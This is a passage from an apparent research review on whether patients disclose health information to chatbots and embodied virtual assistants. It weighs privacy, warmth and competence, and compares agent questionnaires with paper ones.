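| Medicines not taken as agreed | 2.50 | 2.89 | No |
| Eating habits | 2.60 | 2.95 | No |
| Alcohol and tobacco | 2.48 | 2.75 | No |
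| Physical activity | 2.63 | 2.83 | No |

The chatbot did worst on the subjects at the top of the table. The view that people disclose because no one is judging them predicts that it would do best there. The privacy calculus could explain this result, because a record of illegal drug use could do far more damage than a record of skipped exercise. But Frick and colleagues told both groups that medical confidentiality applied, and they did not measure trust or worries about privacy. They suggest that people may equally have thought a chatbot would not understand such things or be much use in diagnosing them.

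The results for sexual topics are hard to reconcile with Jorgenson's. Sexual behaviour was among the chatbot's worst subjects in Germany, while sexual health was the assistant's best in Cincinnati. Neither study used a representative sample, and a slightly longer description of the machine's purpose could have changed what people pictured.

Frick and colleagues also report that people were no more inclined to conceal information from the chatbot than from the physician. This means little, because the concealment scale measured general secretiveness. For example, agreement with one of its statements, "I have an important secret that I've never revealed to anyone", should not depend on whether a chatbot or a physician is asking.

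The second study, by Alsaad and colleagues, is an experiment on an imagined mental health consultation. They conclude that people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to humans, but the difference was significant only when the chatbot was compared with a doctor in person, not with a doctor by chat. People were also significantly less willing to disclose to the doctor by chat than to the doctor in person (p = 0.031).

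That last difference counts against the view that the character is only a channel, because a doctor received the information in both cases and the channel still seemed to matter. The evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be because many people in the chat group suspected that the doctor was a machine. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people hold back from chatbots because nobody seems accountable, because they worry about their data, or because the machine's understanding seems fake. The study measured none of these, so it can't show whether the recipient was the reason.

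The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in May 2026, in which 500 participants wrote simulated reports of either an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed that an AI chatbot would read the report, and others that a doctor would. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the person needed care. They were also about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6. The effect appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

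A tenth of a short report is only four or five words, but those words could mention a stiff neck. The result is better evidence than a rating of willingness to disclose because it comes from what people wrote. Few people find the symptoms involved shameful, so fear of judgement had little to do with the result.

The researchers think people probably wrote less because they expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case. They also mention privacy and doubts about the machine's diagnostic ability. In the calculus, only privacy is a risk of disclosing. The other reasons concern the benefit and are much like the competence view, in which people say more to a listener who can use the information, except that here the competence is the reader's rather than the character's.

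### The organisation behind the character

Interviews with American students suggest that people think about who will read their answers later. For *How does a virtual human earn your trust?* (2022), You, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 17 students from a computer science class about what would make them willing to disclose things to a person and to a virtual human. The students named trust and listening in both cases but meant different things by them.

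For students, trusting a person partly meant expecting confidentiality, while trusting a virtual human meant expecting data security, since someone might be able to read its files. They wanted to know who would see the data, how it would be used and where it would be stored. Trust in a person also depended on that person's expertise. Because a virtual human had no reputation of its own, students asked about the accuracy of its information and the expertise and quality of the organisation behind it.

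Most of the students were at first uncomfortable with the idea of disclosing anything to a virtual human. After the interviewers explained that a trained professional, such as a doctor, would later review the answers to help, nearly all of the students said they were more willing. One said of a virtual human from a doctor's office that "at the end of the day, it's like going to a doctor".

Jorgenson and colleagues argue that patients will keep hiding things because there is a doctor behind the assistant, whereas for these students the doctor was the reason to talk. The privacy calculus is consistent with both, because having a doctor read the answers increases both the benefit of disclosure and the embarrassment. Which is larger presumably depends on the subject and the patient. *Determining factors affecting the user's intention to disclose privacy*, which looks at online health communities,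 similarly reports that users' trust in the physicians had a far larger effect than their trust in the application.

The interviews are suggestive at best. Computer science students probably think about data storage more than most patients do, and seven of the 17 had never used a virtual human. There was also no comparison group, so some students may have become more willing only because the interviewer had explained the idea properly. The students also cared about the character itself, not just who would receive their data. They wanted it to nod, respond to what they had said and have natural expressions, and a large majority said the eeriness of almost-human characters was a barrier.

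### Imagined assistants

Supporters of the other views can object to most of this evidence because hardly anyone in these studies conversed with an assistant, and none of the studies gave people an embodied agent to confide in. Jorgenson's students read a description of an assistant, Frick's participants saw a sample conversation, and Alsaad's saw a screenshot. You's students saw an example of a virtual human but were not interviewed by it. Reis's participants did write reports, but to a reader who never answered.

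If people confide out of social habit, as the warmth view holds, something has to trigger the habit, such as a nod or a kind reply. A sentence stating that a virtual assistant will collect the information provides no such cue. Participants who know only that the listener is a machine can judge it only as a machine, so it's not surprising that they think about data and usefulness.

People may also predict their own behaviour badly. Anderson and Agarwal describe an "empathy gap", in which people who are calm misjudge what they would want if they were frightened or in pain. In one experiment they cite, people being treated for heroin addiction chose between money and an extra dose of their treatment drug, to be received five days later. They valued the dose more if they chose before their treatment for the day than if they chose after it. A healthy student imagining a medical visit could disclose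 more or less in a real one than they predict. They might stop caring about privacy if they had a worrying symptom, or find the truth harder to tell a real doctor than they expected.

The reply weakens the evidence that machines reduce disclosure. It has less effect on the evidence that recipients matter, since the British troops filled in a real questionnaire about their own symptoms. But they didn't interact with a virtual character either, so their answers can't show whether a warm or competent one would have offset the effect of including a space for a name.

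A more awkward problem is that the privacy calculus can explain almost any result. If patients give fuller answers to a friendly agent, its friendliness must have reduced the perceived risk, and if they give fuller answers to an agent in a white coat, the coat must have raised the expected benefit. The view is distinctive only if it includes the prediction that changing who receives the data will affect patients' answers more than changing the agent's character will.

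The effects of the character and the recipient can be hard to separate, because people may use the character to guess who will receive their data. A patient who sees a character in a white coat in a phone app may assume that a doctor will read the answers, even if the company employs no doctors. The coat would then increase disclosure by misleading the patient about who receives the data.

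## Whether warmth or competence matters more for trust

The first two views both expect people to tell more to an agent they trust, but they disagree about what makes people trust it. Most studies can't settle this because they vary only one quality or improve both together. A few more useful studies vary warmth and competence separately, or at least measure both, but their outcomes differ. Some measured trust, others recorded which system people chose, and one measured a swelling on the skin.

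### Doctors and a placebo cream

Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019) reviewed the research on human doctors in *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*. They describe a competent doctor as one who "gets it" and a warm doctor as one who "gets me", and they count not judging the patient as part of warmth. If that classification is right, some of the evidence about fear of judgement also supports the view that warmth matters more, at least when the listener is human.

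Howe and colleagues doubt that warmth matters more than competence in medicine just because people judge warmth first. In ordinary life, competence mostly benefits the person who has it, while warmth benefits the people around them. But a doctor's competence benefits the patient, so the patient has as much reason to look for it as for warmth.

Most of the experiments in the review changed warmth and competence at once. In one, 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome had sham acupuncture, in which the needles never pierce the skin. They reported more relief when the practitioner was "warm, empathetic, and confident", but that could have been due to the empathy, the confidence or the extra conversation.

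The exception is an earlier experiment by Howe and colleagues with 164 healthy volunteers. A research assistant playing the doctor pricked each volunteer's skin with histamine, which raises a small itchy bump, and then applied a cream. The cream was only moisturiser, but she told some volunteers it would reduce the reaction and others it would worsen it.

She also behaved in one of four ways. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name and sat closer, in a room with posters of things like a red panda. To seem cold, she stared at her computer. To seem competent, she spoke fluently and made no mistakes, in a tidy room. To seem incompetent, she hesitated and put the blood pressure cuff on upside down.

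When the doctor seemed both warm and competent, the bump shrank more in volunteers who expected the cream to help than in those who expected it to do harm. When she seemed neither, what she had said about the cream made no difference. When she seemed only warm or only competent, the effect was in between, with no detectable difference between the two. Jarrett (2017), in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent*, adds that the person who measured the bumps did not know how the doctor had behaved, and that her manner did not seem to strengthen the effect of negative expectations.

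The size of a bump on the skin is a better measure than a rating in one respect, because volunteers can't change it to be polite to the doctor. But with four manners and two messages, there were only about 20 volunteers in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between warmth and competence. It also didn't measure trust, choice or disclosure. The size of the bump presumably depended on whether volunteers believed what the doctor told them, and they had nothing sensitive to tell her.

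### Playing well and playing fair

Research on trust in machines has often used games, because a program can be made to play well or badly, and generously or selfishly. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) drew on one such experiment, by Kulms and Kopp (2018). Eighty German students played a puzzle similar to Tetris with a computer partner. The partner placed its blocks either well or badly, and it either accepted whichever block the student suggested or always insisted on the one worth more points.

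Each student then received four tokens and decided how many to give the partner, knowing that each token given away would double in value. Kulms and Kopp used the number given as a measure of trust, scored from 1 to 5.

| Average trust score | Played well | Played badly |
|---|---|---|
| Unselfish partner | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| Selfish partner | 2.50 | 2.10 |

On average across the table, playing well raised trust by 0.97 points and being unselfish raised it by 0.93, so neither quality clearly mattered more. But each raised trust much less without the other. A selfish partner gained only 0.40 points of trust by playing well, and an incompetent one gained only 0.35 by being unselfish. The placebo cream results were somewhat similar, with the largest effect when the doctor had both qualities.

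Christoforakos and colleagues showed people a real robot, Pepper, but only on video. In their first study, 155 people watched it guess which of three shells hid a small object. The competent version was right three times out of four and the incompetent version once. In their second study, 157 people watched the robot advise a human player. The warm version gave good advice to help the player win, while the cold version gave misleading advice and cheered when the player lost.

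Both studies measured trust in two ways. Anticipated trust was people's faith that the robot would provide the best solution when they were unsure. Attributed trustworthiness was how well people thought words such as "honest" and "truthful" described the robot.

| | Competent or incompetent robot | Warm or cold robot |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated trust (1 to 7) | 3.03 against 2.10 | 3.40 against 2.90 |
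| Effect size (partial eta squared) | 0.145 | 0.032 |
| Attributed trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.23 against 2.70 | 3.37 against 2.22 |
| Effect size (partial eta squared) | 0.102 | 0.294 |

Competence had the larger effect on anticipated trust, and warmth had the larger effect on trustworthiness. This is not very surprising, because each quality had its larger effect on the measure that most resembled it. Having faith in someone's solutions is close to thinking them competent, and a robot that has just misled somebody is not honest. The comparison is also between two separate studies, and nobody can say whether guessing two more shells correctly is as big a change in competence as switching sides is in warmth.

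Whether warmth or competence appears to matter more can therefore depend on how researchers ask about trust. Neither study examined which kind of trust patients need before they admit something, which is what matters for disclosure.

### Choosing a system and sharing with one

When people choose between systems, warmth seems to matter more than competence. Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) report in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice* that more people preferred a warm AI system to a competent one, even when the warm one was plainly less competent. *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, an account from the researchers' university, the Technion, puts the number of participants at more than 1,600.

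The systems had no face or voice, so Gilad and colleagues defined warmth by whom a system mainly served. In one example, participants chose between two programs that recommended car insurance. Developers had built the warm program to help people like the participant, and it had learned from 1,000 insurance plans. The competent program used a state-of-the-art network and had learned from 1,000,000 plans, but it was built "to help insurance agents make better offers".

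Most people chose the warm program. Technion presents this as a willingness to sacrifice competence for warmth, but it's not obvious that they sacrificed much. A skilful program that works for the insurance agent may be better at selling the customer a worse policy, in which case a less skilful one would be safer. The result shows that people want a system to act in their interest, which is different from wanting it to be friendly.

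Whether warmth or competence matters more may also change once people have used a system. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) varied both by describing an agent as a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". Hidden humans supplied the agent's replies, so it performed equally well whatever its description. People who expected little competence evaluated it better after using it, but people who had only read the description were more drawn to agents that sounded competent and warm. The experiments measured evaluation and interest in using the agent, and a patient's feelings about a health assistant might well change in a similar way between the waiting room and the first ten questions.

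In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found that people mentioned competence more but acted more on warmth. In one of their nine studies, 113 people wrote down their impressions of AI in health care, hiring, education and facial recognition. Dictionary software classed an average of 11.5% of each impression as about competence and 8.5% as about warmth. Descriptions of human groups usually contain more about warmth than competence.

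Another of the studies had 1,040 people play two rounds of a game with an AI partner. In each round, both players received ten tokens, worth a cent each, and decided how many to transfer to the other. Each transferred token became five for the recipient, so each player finished the round with 50 tokens if both gave everything and 10 if both kept everything. But each token a player gave away reduced that player's own total by one, whatever the partner did.

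People who initially rated their partner as warmer gave it more in the first round (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.005, where 1 would mean no relationship). Initial competence ratings had no detectable relationship with giving (1.02, p = 0.63). In the second round, giving was associated with both warmth (1.39) and competence (1.13), but people made those ratings after the game ended, so their choices may have influenced the ratings.

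This is good evidence that warmth affects cooperation when a little money is at stake. It's a poor test of competence, because the partner only had to choose whether to share, which took no skill. McKee and colleagues also varied competence only indirectly, by having the partner act on its own or wait for the participant to click a button. This moved competence ratings by about 0.3 points out of 5, whereas changing the partner's generosity moved warmth ratings by about 0.8.

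### When one impression changes the other

The effects of warmth and competence are hard to compare because ratings of one often change with the other. A good impression of one can raise the rating of the other (a halo effect) or lower it (compensation).

Howe and colleagues report that judgements of warmth and competence are usually correlated. In the robot studies by Christoforakos and colleagues, ratings of the two correlated at 0.44 and 0.41, although each study set out to change only one of them.

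In the puzzle game, warmth ratings statistically explained why students gave more tokens to an unselfish partner, so Kulms and Kopp stressed the importance of warmth. Competence ratings did not reliably predict how many tokens students gave. But playing well raised the partner's warmth ratings slightly more than being unselfish did (by 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.82). Because of this halo effect, some of the influence attributed to warmth may have come from the partner's skill.

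In the University of Auckland study *Can AI Deliver Empathetic Medical Consultations?*, 124 adults each watched a four-and-a-half-minute video of a consultation about a common cold. The doctor was either a human physician or a digital human, and showed either high or low empathy. High empathy raised ratings of warmth, trust and competence together. The physician and the digital human did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, but about 62 people watched each, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

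This looks like a halo effect, in which a kind doctor also seems capable. It could also be a reasonable inference, since listening carefully is part of being good at medicine, and Howe and colleagues list several behaviors that show both warmth and competence, such as explaining a treatment in plain language. The trial can't show which quality raised trust. Participants also rated somebody else's consultation, and the trial didn't measure what a patient would reveal.

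How competent an AI seems does not always affect how warm it seems. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), changing an AI manager's apparent competence significantly changed its warmth ratings only when it had a male face.

Ratings of warmth and competence can diverge when a patient refuses treatment. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, had 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a patient at home who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, a nurse in some versions and a nursing robot in others, explains why the medicine matters, then either respects the patient's decision or says the patient will have to take it.

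| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Respected the refusal | Overrode the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |

People rated Lena much warmer when she respected the refusal of the medicine, but slightly more competent when she overrode it. This fits compensation between warmth and competence, although the decision could have affected each rating separately. Insisting on the medicine may look like what a medical expert would do. People also rated the human Lena slightly warmer than the robot (4.28 against 3.98), but the two did not differ detectably in competence or trustworthiness.

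Trustworthiness went with competence here, which seems to favour the competence view. However, the differences in both were small, and the raters were not the people being told to take the medicine. Ratings of trustworthiness could also rise while disclosure falls. A patient whom Lena has overruled might agree that she is reliable and honest, but next time hide the pill under their tongue and say nothing. Many people in Levy's survey had concealed disagreement with a clinician's recommendation.

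### A friendly manner and a shared interest

The studies also mean different things by warmth. In the studies of the unselfish puzzle partner, the robot whose goal is for the player to win, and the insurance program built for the customer, warmth means sharing the user's interests. Cheerfulness is a weaker form of warmth, and there is less evidence that it builds trust.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) compared a warm assistant with a neutral one in a study of 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read that experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city, then talked to an assistant, based on the language model GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. The warm version praised people's questions and used emojis, and the neutral version did neither. For some participants, the assistant also explained its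 points with examples from their work or hobbies.

The praise and emojis made the assistant seem warmer but did not detectably increase trust. When the assistant gave no personal examples, they also made it less persuasive. It lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than it did without praise and emojis. This loss of persuasiveness largely disappeared when the assistant included the personal examples.

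Yazan and colleagues also measured reliance, defined as siding with the assistant when deciding whether to approve the budget. Of the people who had first approved it, 54% to 60% changed their minds, and warmth made no detectable difference. Siding with the assistant was associated with trust in its competence (p = 0.040) but not with emotional trust. However, trust was measured after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had just persuaded them. The neutral assistant also scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so it may not have been very cold to begin with. Yazan and colleagues also cite evidence that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate, so warmth and competence may trade off in the system itself as well as in people's impressions.

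### The quality that leads depends on the task

Competence seems to matter more when people have to judge whether an answer is right, as with the robot's guesses or the argument about the flood budget. Warmth seems to matter more when they have to entrust something of their own to another party, such as tokens or the choice of an insurance policy, and need to know what that party wants. When a task involves both, as the puzzle game did, having one quality without the other does little to increase trust.

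Disclosure is probably more like handing over the tokens, because a patient who admits to heavy drinking gives something away and then depends on what others do with it. This favours the warmth view, but only if warmth means being on the patient's side. A character's smile is weak evidence of that, and the intentions that matter may be those of the clinic that receives the answer, as the fourth view holds.

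None of these experiments with machines measured disclosure, so any conclusion about it is inferred from other tasks. The closest evidence in this group is a study by van der Werff and Buckley, cited by Christoforakos and colleagues, in which employees disclosed more to co-workers they saw as competent, and also to those they saw as benevolent. The experiment with medical clothing used virtual characters, but it measured only how comfortable people felt sharing information.

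## Whether embodied agents improve the answers patients give

Much of the evidence about virtual health assistants comes from asking people what they would tell one, or how comfortable they felt. Clinics, however, want an assistant to get fuller or truer answers to their questionnaires, and research on privacy suggests that people's stated willingness to disclose information is a poor predictor of what they go on to disclose.

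### Saying and sharing

Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, asked 6,325 people to share their Amazon purchase histories and offered some of them a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents. They then asked the people who had refused whether they would share for an imaginary bonus of up to a dollar. Each extra 10 cents raised sharing by about 2.3 percentage points when the offer was real, but by only 0.3 or 0.4 points when it was imaginary.

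This may overstate the gap, because the imaginary offers went only to people who had just said no and may not have wanted to reverse themselves a moment later. It's still a reason for caution about experiments on imagined consultations. The effect of the bonus almost disappeared when the offer was imaginary, and an agent's manner or clothing might likewise affect real answers without changing what people say they would be willing to share. Researchers could still use such predictions to compare agents if people shared a little more than they predicted, whichever agent was asking.

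People also both overestimate and underestimate how willing they will be to share. In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), players rated how likely they were to share various pictures, then decided whether to share them in a two-round game. In 57 of the 223 cases rated "very unlikely", the player shared the picture in both rounds. In 46 of the 135 cases rated "likely" or "very likely", the player refused both times. Researchers couldn't correct for errors like these by adding a fixed amount to everyone's stated willingness.

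The mismatch between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour is often called the "privacy paradox", though it may not be much of a paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes studies in which concern about privacy only weakly predicted whether people joined a social network and how much they shared there. According to *An Empathy-Based Sandbox Approach to Bridge the Privacy Gap* (2023), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that people's stated concerns are general, whereas their behaviour in these studies belongs to a specific context. For example, someone who worries about privacy in general can still sensibly show a nurse a rash.

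Questions about intentions can be too general in the same way. Lancelot Miltgen, Crossler and Mahid got different findings when they asked people about disclosure in general than when they asked about specific pieces of information. A single question about comfort with sharing "personal information", like the one Ashrafi and colleagues used for their six avatars, may therefore be a poor predictor of whether someone would admit to a particular thing.

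Asking people afterwards what they revealed doesn't solve the problem either. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of interview chatbots, found a discrepancy between how much private information people thought they had disclosed and how much identifying information their answers contained. In *The Feasibility and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Conversational Agent*, about 80% of 20 patients with alcohol-related liver disease felt they had opened up to an avatar in virtual reality. That feeling may be valuable to patients, but it doesn't measure what they told the avatar.

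Studies that observe what people actually disclose can miss those who drop out before the study begins. Herbert, Marschin and colleagues (2021), in *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, gave 227 students an online survey about their health and personal lives, with "no answer" as an option. The students saw promises of safe data storage, questions that reminded them of privacy risks, both, or neither. All four groups disclosed a great deal. However, 305 of the 546 people who registered for the study left before giving consent, and the most private people may have been among them.

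### Two ratings from one person

Ratings can also mislead when the same person rates an agent's warmth and their own comfort with sharing on one page. A habit of rating generously can raise both, as it may have done in Li and colleagues' study of triage agents. If warmth had no effect on comfort, but half of the variation in each rating came from how generously people rate, the two ratings would still have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that warmth makes people comfortable.

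If each person rates several agents, researchers can check whether each person feels more comfortable with the agents they find warmer. This removes the effect of some people rating every agent highly, but not the halo effect, where liking a particular agent raises all of its ratings. Measuring disclosure itself avoids both problems.

The studies of machines described so far used the following outcomes, and some used more than one.

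| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Stated willingness or comfort | Ashrafi and colleagues (six avatars), Li and colleagues, Cox and colleagues, Alsaad and colleagues, Frick and colleagues, Jorgenson and colleagues, You and colleagues |
| Refused items | Marquardt and colleagues, the Auckland questionnaire trial |
| Length or depth of answers | Kang and Gratch, Powers and colleagues, Cox, Stock and colleagues, Warren-Smith and colleagues, Reis and colleagues, the Auckland questionnaire trial |
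| Distortion | Pfeifer and Bickmore, Lind and colleagues, Schuetzler and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues, the Auckland questionnaire trial |

Of these, only Pfeifer and Bickmore compared what people reported with an outside record, and their record was a pedometer.

### Agents checked against clinicians

Another way to check an agent is to have a clinician interview the same patients. Philip, Micoulaud-Franchi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Virtual human as a new diagnostic tool*, at the Bordeaux sleep clinic where patients had also rated an agent's credibility. In their study, 179 outpatients talked to an animated agent and to a psychiatrist, a few minutes apart and in random order. Both interviews followed the standard criteria for major depression, and the psychiatrist did not know the agent's conclusion.

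The psychiatrist diagnosed depression in 35 patients. The agent identified 17 of them (49%, its sensitivity) and missed 18. It correctly cleared 134 of the 144 patients without depression (93%, its specificity) and wrongly flagged the other 10.

Its reported sensitivity rose with severity, from 21% for mild depression to 57% for moderate and 73% for severe. These figures come from very small groups, and they can't all be right, because Philip and colleagues count nine severely depressed patients and no whole number out of nine comes to 73%.

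Patients rated the agent's acceptability at 25.4 out of 30 on average. Philip and colleagues suggest on this basis that it can win patients' trust and make them feel less judged. But the agent missed half of the people with depression, so a high acceptability score doesn't guarantee good answers.

The missed patients may not have been hiding anything. All 35 reported at least mild symptoms on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire they filled in themselves after the interviews, so they were evidently willing to admit to symptoms on a form. They may have disclosed less to the agent than on the form, or the agent's fixed questions may have missed things that a psychiatrist could draw out by asking more. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give patients the agent's questions on paper.

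Jeanne, another agent at the same clinic, did much better at detecting tobacco use disorder. It asked 139 patients standard questions about smoking and drinking, and a human interviewer made the diagnoses for comparison. Moriceau, Serre and colleagues report in *Development and Validation of an Embodied Conversational Agent* that its sensitivity for tobacco was 91% and its specificity was 96%. The area under the curve was 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. For alcohol it was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.98. The interval is wide because only about 12 of the patients (8.6%) had an alcohol use disorder.

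Smoking may be easier to ask about than depression. A smoker knows how many cigarettes they smoke and has little reason to hide it at a sleep clinic, while a depressed patient has to recognise a loss of interest and decide whether it counts as a symptom.

The patients also answered Jeanne's questions on paper, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. This is reassuring for a clinic that wants to replace the paper form, but it gives no sign that patients told Jeanne anything they left off the form. Comparing Jeanne's results with a human interviewer's diagnosis can't reveal what patients hide from both, so if a patient concealed heavy drinking from Jeanne and the interviewer, that would count as a correct result. The group has since used an agent in a smartphone app to screen the general public, and *Effectiveness and Acceptance of a Smartphone-Based Virtual Agent Screening* (Auriacombe,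 Fournet and colleagues, 2021) reports on its use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Whether scores from an agent match scores on paper

Following patients over time and comparing clinics both depend on measurement equivalence. Two versions of a questionnaire are equivalent if a person in a given state of health would get the same score on either.

In an invented example, patients at a clinic rate their pain from 0 to 100. On paper forms, they average 60 at admission and 50 at discharge, an improvement of 10 points. The same patients would report 4 points more pain to an animated agent.

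| Version at admission | Version at discharge | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Paper (60) | Paper (50) | 10 |
| Agent (64) | Agent (54) | 10 |
| Paper (60) | Agent (54) | 6 |
| Agent (64) | Paper (50) | 14 |

A clinic that always used the agent would measure its patients' improvement correctly, but its patients would seem to leave in more pain than those of an equally good clinic that used paper (54 against 50). A clinic that switched from one to the other between admission and discharge would misjudge the effect of its treatment by 4 points.

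A high correlation between the paper and agent versions doesn't rule out a shift in scores. If every patient scores exactly 4 points higher with the agent, the correlation is perfect, and subtracting 4 from each agent score corrects the shift. This correction doesn't work if the shift varies between patients. For example, if a fifth of patients understate their pain on paper and score 20 points higher with the agent, while the rest score the same on both, the average shift is still 4 points, but subtracting 4 would give every patient the wrong score.

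If some patients hide things on paper, an agent that made them more honest would also change their scores, so it wouldn't be equivalent to the paper version. The clinic would then need new thresholds and comparison averages, because researchers worked out the old ones from less candid answers.

*Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* (Schick, Feine and colleagues, 2022) compared paper, web and text chatbot versions of the same questionnaires about distress and drinking. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 146 young adults, mostly students, completed all three versions in varying orders. The chatbot had a humanlike icon, could make small talk, and showed three moving dots while it "typed".

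| Average | Paper | Web form | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in the past month (10 to 50) | 19.36 | 19.77 | 19.70 |
| Distress in the past week | 11.54 | 11.56 | 11.09 |
| Alcohol use | 3.42 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Social presence (1 to 7) | 1.79 | 1.48 | 2.74 |
| Seconds taken | 185 | 129 | 265 |

Participants found the chatbot more like a social being than the other versions, but their scores for distress and drinking did not differ significantly between versions, even though they considered the alcohol questions the most sensitive. Telling participants that the team would review their answers immediately also made no detectable difference.

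Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two formats are equivalent, but the published averages and correlations allow a rough estimate of how large a shift could have gone unnoticed. Compared with paper, the chatbot probably changed the average monthly distress score by between −0.2 and +0.9 points. On a scale from 10 to 50, that makes the two formats close enough for most comparisons between groups.

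The scores match less closely for individuals. Monthly distress scores on any two versions correlated at 0.87 to 0.89, which implies that one person's scores typically differed by about three points. Schick and colleagues also report an agreement coefficient of 0.96 for this measure, but that figure seems to describe the average of all three versions, and a clinic would use only one. The chatbot doesn't explain these differences, since paper and web scores differed from each other by about as much.

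A bigger worry is that participants had a break of only about a minute between versions, so they could remember their answers and repeat them. Schick and colleagues therefore also compared only the first version each person completed, and again found no differences. But this left only about 49 people for each version, so a two-point shift in monthly distress could easily have gone undetected.

The result also comes from a chatbot without a voice or a moving face, and its social presence was still low, at 2.74 out of 7. The Auckland trial's loneliness results suggest that an animated character might change scores where this chatbot did not.

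### Liking an assistant better than a form

Several studies have asked people which version they prefer. In *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms*, Soni, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) asked paid online workers to answer 21 questions about their social circumstances, once through a chatbot called Dokbot and once on an ordinary online form. About 70% preferred Dokbot, although it took longer (a median of 213 seconds, against 123 for the form). Many found it engaging and conversational, but a few felt uneasy about giving private information in a chat.

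Part of this preference may have been for the layout, because Dokbot showed one question at a time while the form showed them all on one page. Soni and colleagues, who plan to develop Dokbot further, did not examine the quality of the answers. Every question was compulsory, so they couldn't count refusals either.

They also had to discard 185 of their 391 participants for careless responses to the surveys about the two tools. Some had agreed with contradictory statements and others had pasted in text from websites, which shows that people can complete a questionnaire without really answering it. Excluding these participants barely changed the preference for Dokbot, which had been 66%.

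Hospital patients had a similar preference. At a hospital in Eindhoven, te Pas, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *User Experience of a Chatbot Questionnaire Versus a Regular Computer Questionnaire*, gave 40 patients awaiting surgery the same health questions through a chatbot on a tablet and on the hospital's usual computer form. The patients then judged which version each of 26 words, such as "pleasant" or "annoying", fitted better. They favoured the chatbot in about 47% of these judgements and the computer in 8%, and saw no difference in most of the rest. (The published counts add up to slightly more than the total, so at least one of them is wrong.)

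Patients associated the chatbot most strongly with the word "rapid", but they took about the same time to finish both versions of the questionnaire (7.7 and 8.2 minutes). Te Pas and colleagues expect a more pleasant questionnaire to raise response rates and improve answers. This is possible, but they measured neither effect, and some of the patients' enthusiasm may have been for the tablet rather than the chatbot.

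Preferences can also depend on how researchers ask. In ter Stal and colleagues' study of Sylvia and Egbert, older adults answered 50 questions that assessed their frailty. They then rated their intention to use the app at a median of 6 out of 7, but only a minority said during the session that they wanted to use it. One man said he wouldn't use it himself but would recommend it to others who might benefit, which may explain some of the high ratings.

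An avatar can also make a questionnaire more awkward to fill in. In *Single Vs Dual*, Ashrafi, Vona and colleagues (2024) had 43 people complete a 26-item quality-of-life questionnaire with an avatar that read out the questions, either on the same tablet as the questions or on a second one. Thirty-six people preferred a single tablet and four preferred two. Those who preferred one mentioned having to shift their attention between screens. Even so, Mia appeared on a separate tablet in the later clinic trial.

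Some participants felt that the avatar was more present on a screen of its own, which is an argument for the second tablet. If warmth encourages disclosure, this presence should help patients open up, but it could make them more guarded if they disclose because no one is judging them. Ashrafi and colleagues measured usability rather than patients' answers, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

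### Easier answers and more honest ones

An assistant could improve a clinic's data by reading questions aloud and explaining terms, as staff often do now, even if patients became no more candid. A voice-only assistant could probably do the same.

Many studies have not included the people who most need this help. The students in Schick's study found the chatbot more difficult than paper, but they could read well and didn't need an assistant. Ter Stal and colleagues wanted to reach frail older people, who are less likely than others to return questionnaires but refuse face-to-face interviews less often. Yet all of their participants had at least moderate skill with technology, and the study excluded one person who had too little computer experience to finish. One 73-year-old woman was tired of reading the agent's messages and wanted it to speak ("open your mouth yourself!").

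In principle, researchers could separate better understanding from greater honesty by comparing answers to harmless questions, such as how far people can walk, with answers to embarrassing ones. Mia's questionnaire includes both kinds. Better understanding should improve both sets of answers equally, while greater honesty should mainly change answers to the embarrassing questions.

Reaching more patients is a benefit in itself, but it also affects comparisons between clinics. Suppose that 80 of a clinic's 100 patients complete a paper questionnaire and have an average pain score of 50. An assistant then helps another 15 patients complete it, and these patients, who are sicker, average 70. The clinic's average rises to about 53, although nobody has changed an answer. The clinic now has a more accurate picture of its patients, but its average looks worse than that of a similar clinic whose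 sickest patients didn't respond.

In the trial of Mia, patients in the clinic answered nearly every question with or without the agent, so Mia could hardly have raised completion rates. Patients filling out a long form alone at home might benefit more.

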